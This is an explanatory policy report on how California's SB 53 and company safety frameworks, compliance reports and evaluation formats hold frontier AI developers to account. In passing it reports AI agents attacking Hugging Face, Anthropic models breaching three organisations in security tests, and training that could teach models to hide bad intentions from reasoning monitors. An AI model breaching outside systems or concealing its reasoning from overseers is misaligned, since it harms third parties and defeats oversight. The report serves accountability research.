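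The committee saw thresholds as a way to hold companies to account, because outside experts could test models against them and check the developer's report. That works well for B's virology test if outsiders can obtain the questions. A's threshold of "meaningful" help is harder to check, because A can always argue that an outside tester counted too little help as meaningful.

Weight security is even harder for outsiders to judge, because they can't test it by using the model, and customers can't tell from security certificates which company's weights would be harder to steal.

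### What a developer can withhold

Developer B may redact its security section only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

Nobody has to approve the redaction, and SB 53 doesn't require B to give the state the full text. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of developers' records, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would presumably need an investigation or a lawsuit to obtain unredacted copies.

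But a company that wants to hide details can leave them out more easily than it can redact them. If B's framework promised only to "restrict access to model weights", B would have nothing to redact, justify or keep on file. A framework with several redactions may therefore come from a more careful company than a framework with none. If readers treat every redaction as a bad sign, they will encourage companies to write vaguely.

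Some redactions are justified because the details would help a thief. But a reader can't tell whether a redaction protects a strong defence or hides a weak one. Only someone who sees the full text and the controls themselves could tell, and SB 53 doesn't appoint anyone to check.

Companies send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally, but the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The July draft would have made companies publish the assessments on their websites.

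### How the bill lost its audit requirement

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both SB 1047 and SB 53, and both required audits at some point. SB 1047 would have made developers hire a third-party auditor to check their compliance. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill's focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and he called for rules based on empirical evidence. He then commissioned the working group that produced the California Report.

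That report called third-party risk assessment "essential". In July 2025, Wiener agreed to amend SB 53 to require annual independent audits of large developers from 2030. The delay was a response to complaints that there were too few qualified auditors, no settled standards for their work, and obstacles to giving them model access. The July analysis calls the delay a "four-year runway" for the auditing market.

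Auditors would have assessed whether the developer had followed its safety protocol (the draft's name for the framework) and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's practices. The second test would have addressed vague writing, such as a promise of "appropriate" security, which might have failed that test even if the developer had easily passed the first. The developer would have kept the full audit report and sent a high-level summary to the Attorney General, who would have included it in an annual public report.

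By September the bill no longer required audits. The September analysis lists this first among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. The audits would not have started until 2030, so the shortage of auditors in 2025 is not a convincing reason for dropping the requirement altogether.

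The audit was one of several provisions that would have given the public more to compare:

| Subject | Amended draft, July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in the framework | "Specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each matter |
| Whether outsiders could reproduce the company's assessments | Framework must address it | Not required |
| Outside evaluators | Time and extent of their access, their independence, and limits on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
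| Decision to release a model | Reasons, process and limits of the evidence | No account of the decision itself |
| Ability to shut models down | Framework must state whether the company has it | Not required |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries |
| Annual independent audit | From 2030 | None |

The row on evaluators may matter most in the short run. Under the law as enacted, a developer can report that an outside organisation tested its model without stating that the testers had two days, or that their contract barred them from publishing what they found. The draft would have required the developer to disclose both, which would have taken almost no effort because the developer already knows the terms it agreed to.

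In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Wiener predicted that audit provisions could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September 2026, while still governor, Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, but neither requires developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Days later he issued an executive order asking experts how to strengthen the state's laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the proposals under consideration included having outside parties verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that state law requires.

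### Trust but verify

Bommasani and colleagues based the California Report's principles on "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice. They argue that AI changes so fast that writing detailed rules early may entrench bad ones, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Frontier companies hold much of the expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own practices and makes them disclose the evidence. Legislators can use that evidence to write better rules later.

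The Carnegie writers are not detached observers, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group behind the California Report and has since joined Anthropic. But they don't present SB 53 as complete, and they want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. In their view, California also still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. If the state pressed for more detail, the two frameworks in the table could become much easier to compare, even if the list of topics stayed the same.

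Before SB 53, a company that released a model without following its own safety policy might not have broken any law, according to the California Report, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. A large developer can now face a civil penalty for failing to comply with its framework. Customers and rivals therefore have more reason to take a published framework seriously, provided that someone can find out when the company breaks it.

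*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law fails to provide a systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute's text supports ARI on this point, although Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. The law protects some staff who report violations and requires incident reports, both of which could expose a broken promise, but it assigns no one to check whether developers keep their promises when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

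The California Report predicts that competition will become a "race to the top" when companies' safety measures are "publicly disclosed and verified", because companies that fell short would stand out. SB 53 requires disclosure but not the verification this argument depends on.

The duty to comply with their own frameworks may even discourage developers from making ambitious promises. Suppose Developer A promises a review before anyone outside the training team uses a model, while Developer B promises one only before "extensive" use. A single early user would put A in breach, but B could still defend itself after hundreds. A cautious lawyer at A would advise copying B's wording. Customers could give A a reason to keep its stricter promise by favouring it, but only if they read the frameworks closely enough to notice the difference.

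SB 53 requires companies to report some of what they do as well as what they promise, so critics who argue that it records promises rather than conduct are only partly right. For dangerous capabilities, the transparency report must summarise the company's assessments and their results. The law reveals least about conduct in weight security and internal use, the two areas that outsiders already found hardest to observe. For weight security, the public gets the company's promise and perhaps a line in the transparency report about steps taken for that model. For internal use, it gets only the promise, unless the company volunteers more.

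Supporters can reply that a modest law does more good than a stricter one that fails to pass, and the veto of SB 1047 lends that argument some support. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports signs of an emerging consensus on laws that require companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. A law that didn't let companies set their own terms might not have spread so easily.

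California may now move beyond that consensus. On November 18, 2026, the state released the recommendations that Newsom had ordered. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, set by the state, and independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The standards would limit developers' freedom to choose their own thresholds, and the independent testing would end the reliance on developers' own claims. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, which goes further than the disclosure that legislators cut in 2025. These changes would need new legislation, which legislators can propose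 from December 7.

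## Companies' own reports on whether they kept their commitments

California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but outsiders rarely learn of a breach unless the company tells them, for instance in a compliance report. Suppose a framework promises that outside specialists will try to steal the company's model weights every six months. A system card describes one model, so it might never mention these trials, which test the protection of every model. In a compliance report, the company would state that two trials were due last year and explain why the second took place five weeks late.

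Producing such a report takes five steps:

1. The company lists its commitments and splits each into parts that someone can check, such as who attacks, how often and which systems.
2. It gathers evidence for each part, such as the testers' contract, the dates and their findings.
3. It records every departure, including the harmless ones.
4. Someone outside the security team compares the draft with the raw records and looks for systems missing from the list.
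5. The company publishes the result, including how many commitments it checked. "Two departures" means little to readers who don't know whether the company checked five commitments or 200.

SB 53 requires only part of this reporting. Its transparency reports cover what a developer did for the model it is releasing, so promises unrelated to a release, such as running trials every six months, can go unreported.

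### What Anthropic has promised to report

Anthropic comes closest to publishing a regular compliance report. Its voluntary safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on February 24. It introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security and other safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from the company's models every three to six months. The policy leaves SB 53's requirements to separate documents, so a Risk Report doesn't necessarily cover the promises that California can enforce.

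Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a Risk Report covers every model that was public on a date no more than 30 days before the report's publication, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each model, it describes the threats, test results and safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic had revised the policy four times by July.

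Most of each report is risk assessment. The compliance part covers "noteworthy" departures from the safeguards described in the previous report, decisions to use new models internally between reports, and missed Roadmap goals. Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to list every commitment and state whether it was kept. Under the policy, Anthropic will either keep to the safeguards it has described or report noteworthy changes, so it can drop a safeguard without breaking the policy if it reports the change. Anthropic also decides which changes are noteworthy.

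In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic spent less than a page looking back on its Roadmap and development decisions, which is understandable for a first report written when the Roadmap was new. The August report has a whole section on failures in safety processes. The full report is 186 pages long, according to the AI blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic calls its Roadmap goals public goals and not "hard commitments", so missing one isn't a breach. An earlier post by thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." But Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly. In the Roadmap's April 2 log entry, it recorded that it had started two ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Starting a research project is much easier than finishing one. Anthropic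 also promised to publish a follow-up goal within six weeks of March 29 or announce that there would be none, and on May 5 it removed the data-retention content. Outsiders can check that this update came on time, but they can't judge the report, which went to the company's leadership.

### Redactions and reviewers

Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and its policy allows redactions for other reasons too. Since version 3.4, it has had to disclose the existence of each redaction. But in the same version, Anthropic narrowed access inside the company. Under version 3.0, it promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Under version 3.4, it promises that report to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted copy. Anthropic says some information has become too sensitive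 to share widely in a growing company. As a result of the change, fewer employees can tell whether the public version is misleading.

Anthropic has also loosened its requirement for an internal check. Version 3.0 said that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each report, but version 3.4 says only that Anthropic will solicit internal feedback. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a precedent for the stricter arrangement. It came with a review by two named employees and another by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic let both sets of reviewers see the redacted text and asked them to comment on it (Anthropic, 2025).

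Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Anthropic says none of its models has crossed that threshold. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review anyway, but it did not request one for the August report.

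METR did review one section of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew partly on non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR did not find that the risk was high. The public could read a company's safety claim alongside an informed outsider's objection, which is rare.

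The policy lets Anthropic keep some compliance findings from the public. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic must investigate and give its board quarterly updates. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly but only "may" tell the public. It also promises to commission an independent compliance review about once a year, but does not promise to publish the result.

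### Departures that Anthropic disclosed

In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy in the policy's first year. It had completed a round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the specified tests for autonomy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage might have required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they could have understated that ability. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

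Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems plausible for a three-day delay. In response, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the specific safety margin with a more general requirement. Both changes may have been sensible, since Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet predict the margin reliably. But a company can improve its compliance record by relaxing the rules it breaks, so a compliance report should show the old rule beside the new one.

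The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a much larger failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody who might have noticed the problem saw the traffic.

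Anthropic then used one of its models to search the contractors' messages, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about the past, though it depends on whether the model flagged the right transcripts.

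Anthropic had missed the problem in its February report because it didn't consider these platforms a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The error came at the first of the five steps. An honest reviewer who checked every item in the report could have approved it, because the platforms weren't on the list. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely.

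Another admission concerns the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions, and they try to keep it from affecting the model's rewards in training because that could teach the model to hide such intentions. Anthropic disclosed that the reward calculation had access to the reasoning in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and in smaller shares for several other models. In the passage that thezvi quotes, the company admits that it had believed the problem was almost entirely fixed before it found more cases.

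A developer that runs the tests it promised to run hasn't departed from its commitment, even if it learns little from the results. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report, in which the company is less confident about an unreleased model than it was in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in ability.

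### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to publish a regular report on whether it kept the commitments in its safety framework. The nearest equivalents are the documents they release with individual models, which mostly cover test results and safeguards. Readers can check these against the framework for omissions, but can't learn from them whether the company broke a commitment between releases.

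On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a detailed technical report on its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Such a report can reveal more about a single event than a compliance report would. But OpenAI wrote it after the attack had become public, whereas nobody outside Anthropic seems to have known about the missing filters. The Next Web found that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards. They may have had no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have kept quiet about what they found.

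### An internal auditor who answers to the board

Companies could find more of these failures themselves if they had staff whose job was to look for them. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose adapting internal audit, which is already standard in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors report directly to the board, not to the managers whose work they check. The head of internal audit draws up a plan of audits, usually for the next 12 months, based on where the risks are greatest, and the board approves it.

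The auditors could work at three levels:

- **Models:** whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what a model can really do, and whether filters hold up against determined users
- **Systems:** whether access controls, logging, monitoring and protection of model weights work in daily operation
- **Governance:** whether the right people approve releases, how often anyone overrides them, and whether the company's public statements are accurate

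An audit of systems would have had the best chance of catching Anthropic's missing filters. Such an audit tests whether logs capture the activity they should, so an auditor could have sent a harmless test message through a contractor's account and looked for it in the logs. A governance audit would probably have found a sound policy and a responsible committee. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and suffered a large data breach in 2017.

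Annual audits are the norm in other industries, but an AI developer can change a great deal in a year. The researchers suggest more frequent checks for the areas of highest risk, and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. They favour an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists, so that outsiders contribute expertise without seeing every secret. Technical staff who move into auditing would have to wait before examining controls they had helped to design.

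These assessments don't help outsiders if the findings stay with the board. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to report the results to their board or an equivalent body, which strengthens oversight but gives customers nothing to compare. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see purely internal audits as "marking one's own homework". A company could publish a short summary without exposing its defences, for example that it completed 14 audits and found three serious problems, one of which was still unfixed after 90 days. A rival would then look worse if it published nothing or had the same problem open two years in a row.

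### Whether candour is punished

Admitting a failure exposes a company to criticism that a silent rival avoids. Anthropic's disclosure led to a headline about 133 million unfiltered chats. After Anthropic revealed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during security tests, Rep. Casar's office (2026) released an oversight letter to the company. In a follow-up letter, also released by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress called Anthropic's unwillingness to provide the information they requested "deeply concerning".

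This is weaker evidence for the objection than it appears. The breaches had harmed outsiders, so Congress might have asked questions even if it had learned of them some other way. The follow-up letter criticised Anthropic for saying too little and asked it for a report as thorough as OpenAI's. The August Risk Report also raised thezvi's opinion of the company somewhat, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all. Disclosing mistakes hurts a company most among readers who give the benefit of the doubt to rivals that disclose nothing.

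Invented figures show when a company would rather stay silent. Suppose admitting a departure costs it $10 million in fines and lost business. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the truth comes out and costs it $30 million, an expected loss of $6 million. It therefore stays silent. There are two common proposals for changing this:

| Rule | Cost of admitting | Expected cost of silence, 20% chance of exposure | Expected cost of silence, 5% chance |
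|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Safe harbour that halves the cost of admitting | $5 million | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Duty to report, with a $40 million penalty for concealment | $10 million | $14 million | $3.5 million |
| Both | $5 million | $14 million | $3.5 million |

A safe harbour reduces or removes the penalty for companies that report their own departures. It matters more now that breaking a framework can be illegal, because an honest compliance report may amount to admitting that the company broke the law. But if the protection is too broad, a company could break a promise deliberately, report it and face no penalty. Limiting the protection to accidental departures that the company reports promptly and then fixes would prevent most of this abuse.

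Requiring all companies to report when they depart from their commitments would make staying silent riskier. It would also make the reports easier to interpret, since readers could compare one company's failures with everyone else's. Rivals would benefit too. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps, and it found breaches by its own models in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. A company that discloses a failure bears any harm that follows but shares the benefit with its competitors, which is a good reason not to leave disclosure to each company's choice.

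Neither rule works in the last column, where the chance of exposure is only 5%. Hidden practices are most likely to fall there, so a duty to report would still depend on whistleblowers or auditors to make concealment risky. The duty would also give companies another reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments. Regulators could counter this by setting a minimum list of commitments that every company has to report on.

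## Why reports need a common format to be compared

Even if every developer had to report on the same commitments, readers might not be able to compare the results. Suppose two developers both promise to publish how often their newest model completes a dangerous task, such as working out why a virology experiment failed. Developer A gives its model one attempt at each task and reports a success rate of 5%. Developer B gives its model ten attempts, counts a task as solved if any of them works, and reports 40%. Both reports are truthful, and the models could be equally dangerous.

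A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails all ten with a probability of 0.95^10, or about 60%. It therefore succeeds at least once about 40% of the time:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard for the model and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Readers can't check the first assumption from a single average, so they can't convert A's figure into B's even if both companies state how many attempts they allowed. Three models that score 5% on single attempts could have very different scores on the best of ten:

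| How the model's successes are spread | Single attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance on every task | 5% | 40% |
| 10% chance on half the tasks, no chance on the rest | 5% | 33% |
| Certain success on one task in 20, no chance on the rest | 5% | 5% |

Which figure matters more depends on the threat. Someone writing malicious code can run it and ask again if it fails, so the best of ten attempts is closer to the danger. An attacker who needs weeks in a laboratory to test the advice gets far fewer attempts. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) expect average and maximum scores to be the most informative in most cases.

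### Other choices that move a score

Safeguards can change a result even more than the number of attempts can. A model that refuses 80% of the questions and answers 60% of the rest correctly scores 12%, which is what an ordinary user would get. With its safeguards off, it might score 60%, which is what someone who stole the model weights would get. But McCaslin and colleagues mention two tests in which an OpenAI model did better with its safeguards on, perhaps because the training that removed them had also damaged the model.

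Scores also depend on the tools the model may use, such as web search, and on how hard the testers try to draw out its full ability. McCaslin and colleagues offer an invented results table as an example of good reporting. In it, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with extra scaffolding, which is software that helps it plan and use tools. It reaches 63.7% when the testers also raise its time limits and take the best of five attempts. The last step changes two things at once, so even from this table readers can't tell which one mattered. Careful testers need a way to show how hard they tried, because a low score looks safe.

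The form of a test's questions can change how models compare. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked at OpenAI's results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress from o1 to o3. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but SecureBio only published its recommended method afterwards.

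Scores also mean little without something to compare them with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. This comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

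A company may test an early version of a model but release a more capable one. A reader who doesn't know this will assume the old score describes the new model.

Test reports very often leave out details of this kind. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, from AI tests in general and not only safety tests. It found that 96.5% of model and test combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both tested a model, the developers' entries included an average of 0% of these settings, and the outsiders' included 16.6%.

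Reuel and colleagues also found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the 5% cut-off doesn't account for random variation. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores on two runs will differ by more than five points over 40% of the time. A standard report therefore needs to include a margin of error with each score.

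### What a standard report would contain

SB 53 lists the topics a safety framework must cover but doesn't define fields for companies to fill in. STREAM supplies many of the fields for evaluations. Two proposals from April 2026 cover internal deployment: *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues) and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues). The table combines some of their suggestions with others that follow from the problems described so far.

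| Area | Fields that can be numbers | Fields that need a defined scale |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Questions in the test; attempts per question; average and best scores, with margins of error; human experts' score; hours spent drawing out the ability | Tested model (the released version, a near-final one or an early one); safeguards (on, reduced or off); tools allowed |
| Safeguards | Share of harmful requests blocked; share of harmless requests blocked by mistake; hours testers spent trying to get past the safeguards | Skill of the attackers the testers imitated |
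| Security | People with access to model weights; trial break-ins in the past year; median days to fix a serious flaw | Strongest type of attacker the defences should stop; who checked this |
| Internal deployment | Staff with access; days between first use and review; share of changes to training code that an expert reviewed | How long the model works without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days); how far it exceeds the company's best public model |
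| Governance | Times executives overruled a safety recommendation; staff concerns raised and resolved; overdue fixes | Who can stop a release; outside testers' freedom to publish (free, after company review, or none) |

Some essential information doesn't fit either column. Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions they think would bring significant benefits at little cost or risk to companies. The first three are about which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, and what safeguards apply to internal use. Only the fourth, about human review of changes to the training process, is answered with a number. A numbers-only format would therefore leave out most of what they consider worth asking first.

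Reports also need to define their numbers. Suppose a developer's experts review 900 small changes to its training code, averaging ten lines each, and skip 100 large ones averaging 360 lines. The developer can truthfully report that experts reviewed 90% of the changes, though they saw only 20% of the changed lines. Delaney and colleagues see a similar problem with reporting the share of a company's engineering tasks that a model can do. Someone has to decide how to count and weight the tasks, and how much human help a model can receive and still be counted as having done the work itself.

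The number of recorded security breaches can mislead when reported alone. Suppose Developer A records 12 breaches in a year and Developer B records four. A looks worse, but suppose each also stages 20 breaches to test its monitoring, and A catches 18 while B catches four. If the staged breaches resemble real ones, A probably had about 13 real breaches and missed one, while B probably had about 20 and missed 16. A standard format should require both the number of recorded breaches and the test results, because otherwise a developer could look safer by monitoring less carefully.

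A defined scale can make comparison easy even when companies won't give exact figures. The Future of Life Institute compared how eight companies handled outside testing, using ranges for the longest access any tester had before release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks, Google DeepMind three to five, and xAI more than five. A single grade for outside testing would have hidden these differences and others. OpenAI and xAI each gave at least one tester a version without safety training, while Google DeepMind's testers got the ordinary model with its filters off. OpenAI named its testers, and the other two did not.

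Filling in every field would show readers why two scores differ, but to make the scores comparable, all developers would also need to report at least one result under the same conditions, such as a single attempt by the released model with its safeguards off and no web search. They could then add any tests they thought more realistic. This needn't take much extra work. Developer B in the opening example could calculate its single-attempt rate by averaging the ten attempts it had already run.

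### The formats companies can use now

STREAM gives the most detailed instructions for reporting evaluations. Version 1, from August 2025, has 28 criteria in six groups, covering the threat, the test's construction and grading, the methods used to draw out the model's ability, the model's performance, the comparison with humans, and the developer's conclusions. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. All the information must be in one document, so an expert score published elsewhere doesn't count. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent party and include that party's attestation instead.

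The STREAM standard covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It does not cover trials that measure how much a model helps human volunteers, or open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave. It also grades the reporting, not the test itself, so a developer can earn full marks for describing a bad test thoroughly. A thorough description is still useful because it lets readers see that the test is bad.

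Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write the STREAM standard, used it to grade the companies' reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out before the standard existed. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report gave at least part of the information. But for any single test, the Gemini report fully or partly met at most five of 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. Some details missing from the account of one test therefore appeared elsewhere in the three reports, which weakens any argument that those details are too sensitive or too much work to publish.

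None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's ability, or a statement of what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. The last omission matters most for a claim of safety, because a company that chooses its threshold after seeing the score can always set it just above that score.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has a broader format, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. This voluntary questionnaire is based on the 11 actions in a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that promised to take part when it opened in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The OECD published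 the first 19 reports together, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* counted 25 by May 4, 2026.

Participants must answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report at least once a year. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they don't verify the substance of the answers. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list if the answers prove inaccurate or its conduct doesn't match them, though someone outside the OECD would usually have to discover the problem.

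The OECD's reports are easier to compare than company documents with different headings because every organisation answers the same questions. But the questions have to suit telecoms companies as well as frontier developers, and version 2.0 is also open to organisations that only deploy other companies' models. Questions broad enough for all of them are unlikely to cover details such as how many attempts a model had at a virology task.

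The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, publishes technical reports on how its members put their safety frameworks into practice. Between April 2025 and February 2026 it covered capability tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments, followed by *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its first report on a single type of risk. These reports offer guidance but don't set a common reporting format. The forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what members do or have considered doing. It notes that prescribed standards do not yet exist, and that the lack of technical standards can make outside assessors' results hard to compare. Since the forum's members include the companies that would have to report in a common format, they could agree on one without waiting for a law.

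The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force, because companies that sign it commit to sending reports to the EU's AI Office. According to Delaney and colleagues, a model report must, among other things, describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop or oversee other models, justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, and describe all security measures. The code also has a template, the Model Documentation Form, but it mainly covers technical facts such as a model's size and training data, not the results of safety tests. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal deployments companies should disclose. Two companies could therefore describe their internal use in ways as different as the two hypothetical frameworks under SB 53.

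The software behind Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards collects results that are already public, matches different names for the same model or test, and marks what is missing. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language one, where a missing setting becomes a sentence explaining that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. Companies don't have to complete a new form, but the software can't recover information they never published, so this approach suits evaluations much better than weight security or internal deployment.

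### Objections to a fixed format

AI testing is young, so a standard could lock in poor methods. If regulators had standardized the virology test in early 2025, they might have chosen the version on which o1 and o3 tied. A format that specifies which facts to report about any test will stay useful longer than one that names the tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report scores on two named tests of AI research and software engineering, but concede that the best models may soon score too high on them to be told apart.

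Standards usually handle changes by issuing numbered versions, as STREAM and the OECD framework do, but each revision makes new results harder to compare with old ones. If OpenAI had replaced its virology test with the harder one, o3's score would have appeared to drop from 59% to 44%, even though the model hadn't changed. Reporting results on both versions for one generation of models would show readers how much of a change came from the test.

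Companies may also fill in the boxes without telling readers anything. The OECD's checks make this easy because they reject empty answers but accept vague ones. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking narrow questions, which are hard to answer vaguely, though a company can still answer them falsely. For example, they ask whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the test was developed, which one bland sentence could satisfy.

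Companies may also treat the required fields as the most they need to disclose. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk with their own list and stress that it isn't exhaustive. The risk seems greatest for companies that already publish more than a standard would require, since they could cut back and still call themselves fully compliant. Readers would notice the cuts if the format kept each company's earlier answers next to its new ones.

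Formats also tend to reward what is easy to count. Under STREAM's scoring, stating the number of questions in a test can earn as many points as explaining how testers drew out the model's ability, although the explanation takes more work and often tells readers more. A company that wanted a high score would start with the easy points. Reuel and colleagues avoid this by showing only what is missing, without grades or rankings. But a busy customer may want a grade, and companies may not feel much pressure from a list of gaps. Reuel and colleagues also found that the documentation for a typical existing test had only 10.7% of the fields filled, so nearly everyone would have a long list at first.

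A small set of required fields, with free text for the rest, is a reasonable compromise. The required fields would be those needed to interpret a result, such as the model version, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards. Reporting these takes almost no effort, because the testers must have known them to run the test. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. Fields on security and internal deployment would take more work. Charnock and colleagues expect most of that work to come at the start, when a company has to draw up a list of its internal models, but they haven't measured it.

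Some required fields won't suit every company or model, so standards often let companies "comply or explain". Delaney and colleagues propose a similar rule: a company that leaves out a listed type of evidence must explain why that evidence would be uninformative in its case. They cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR wrote that some sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model's ability to act on its own was too limited. Without that explanation, readers couldn't have told whether METR had considered the tests or forgotten them.

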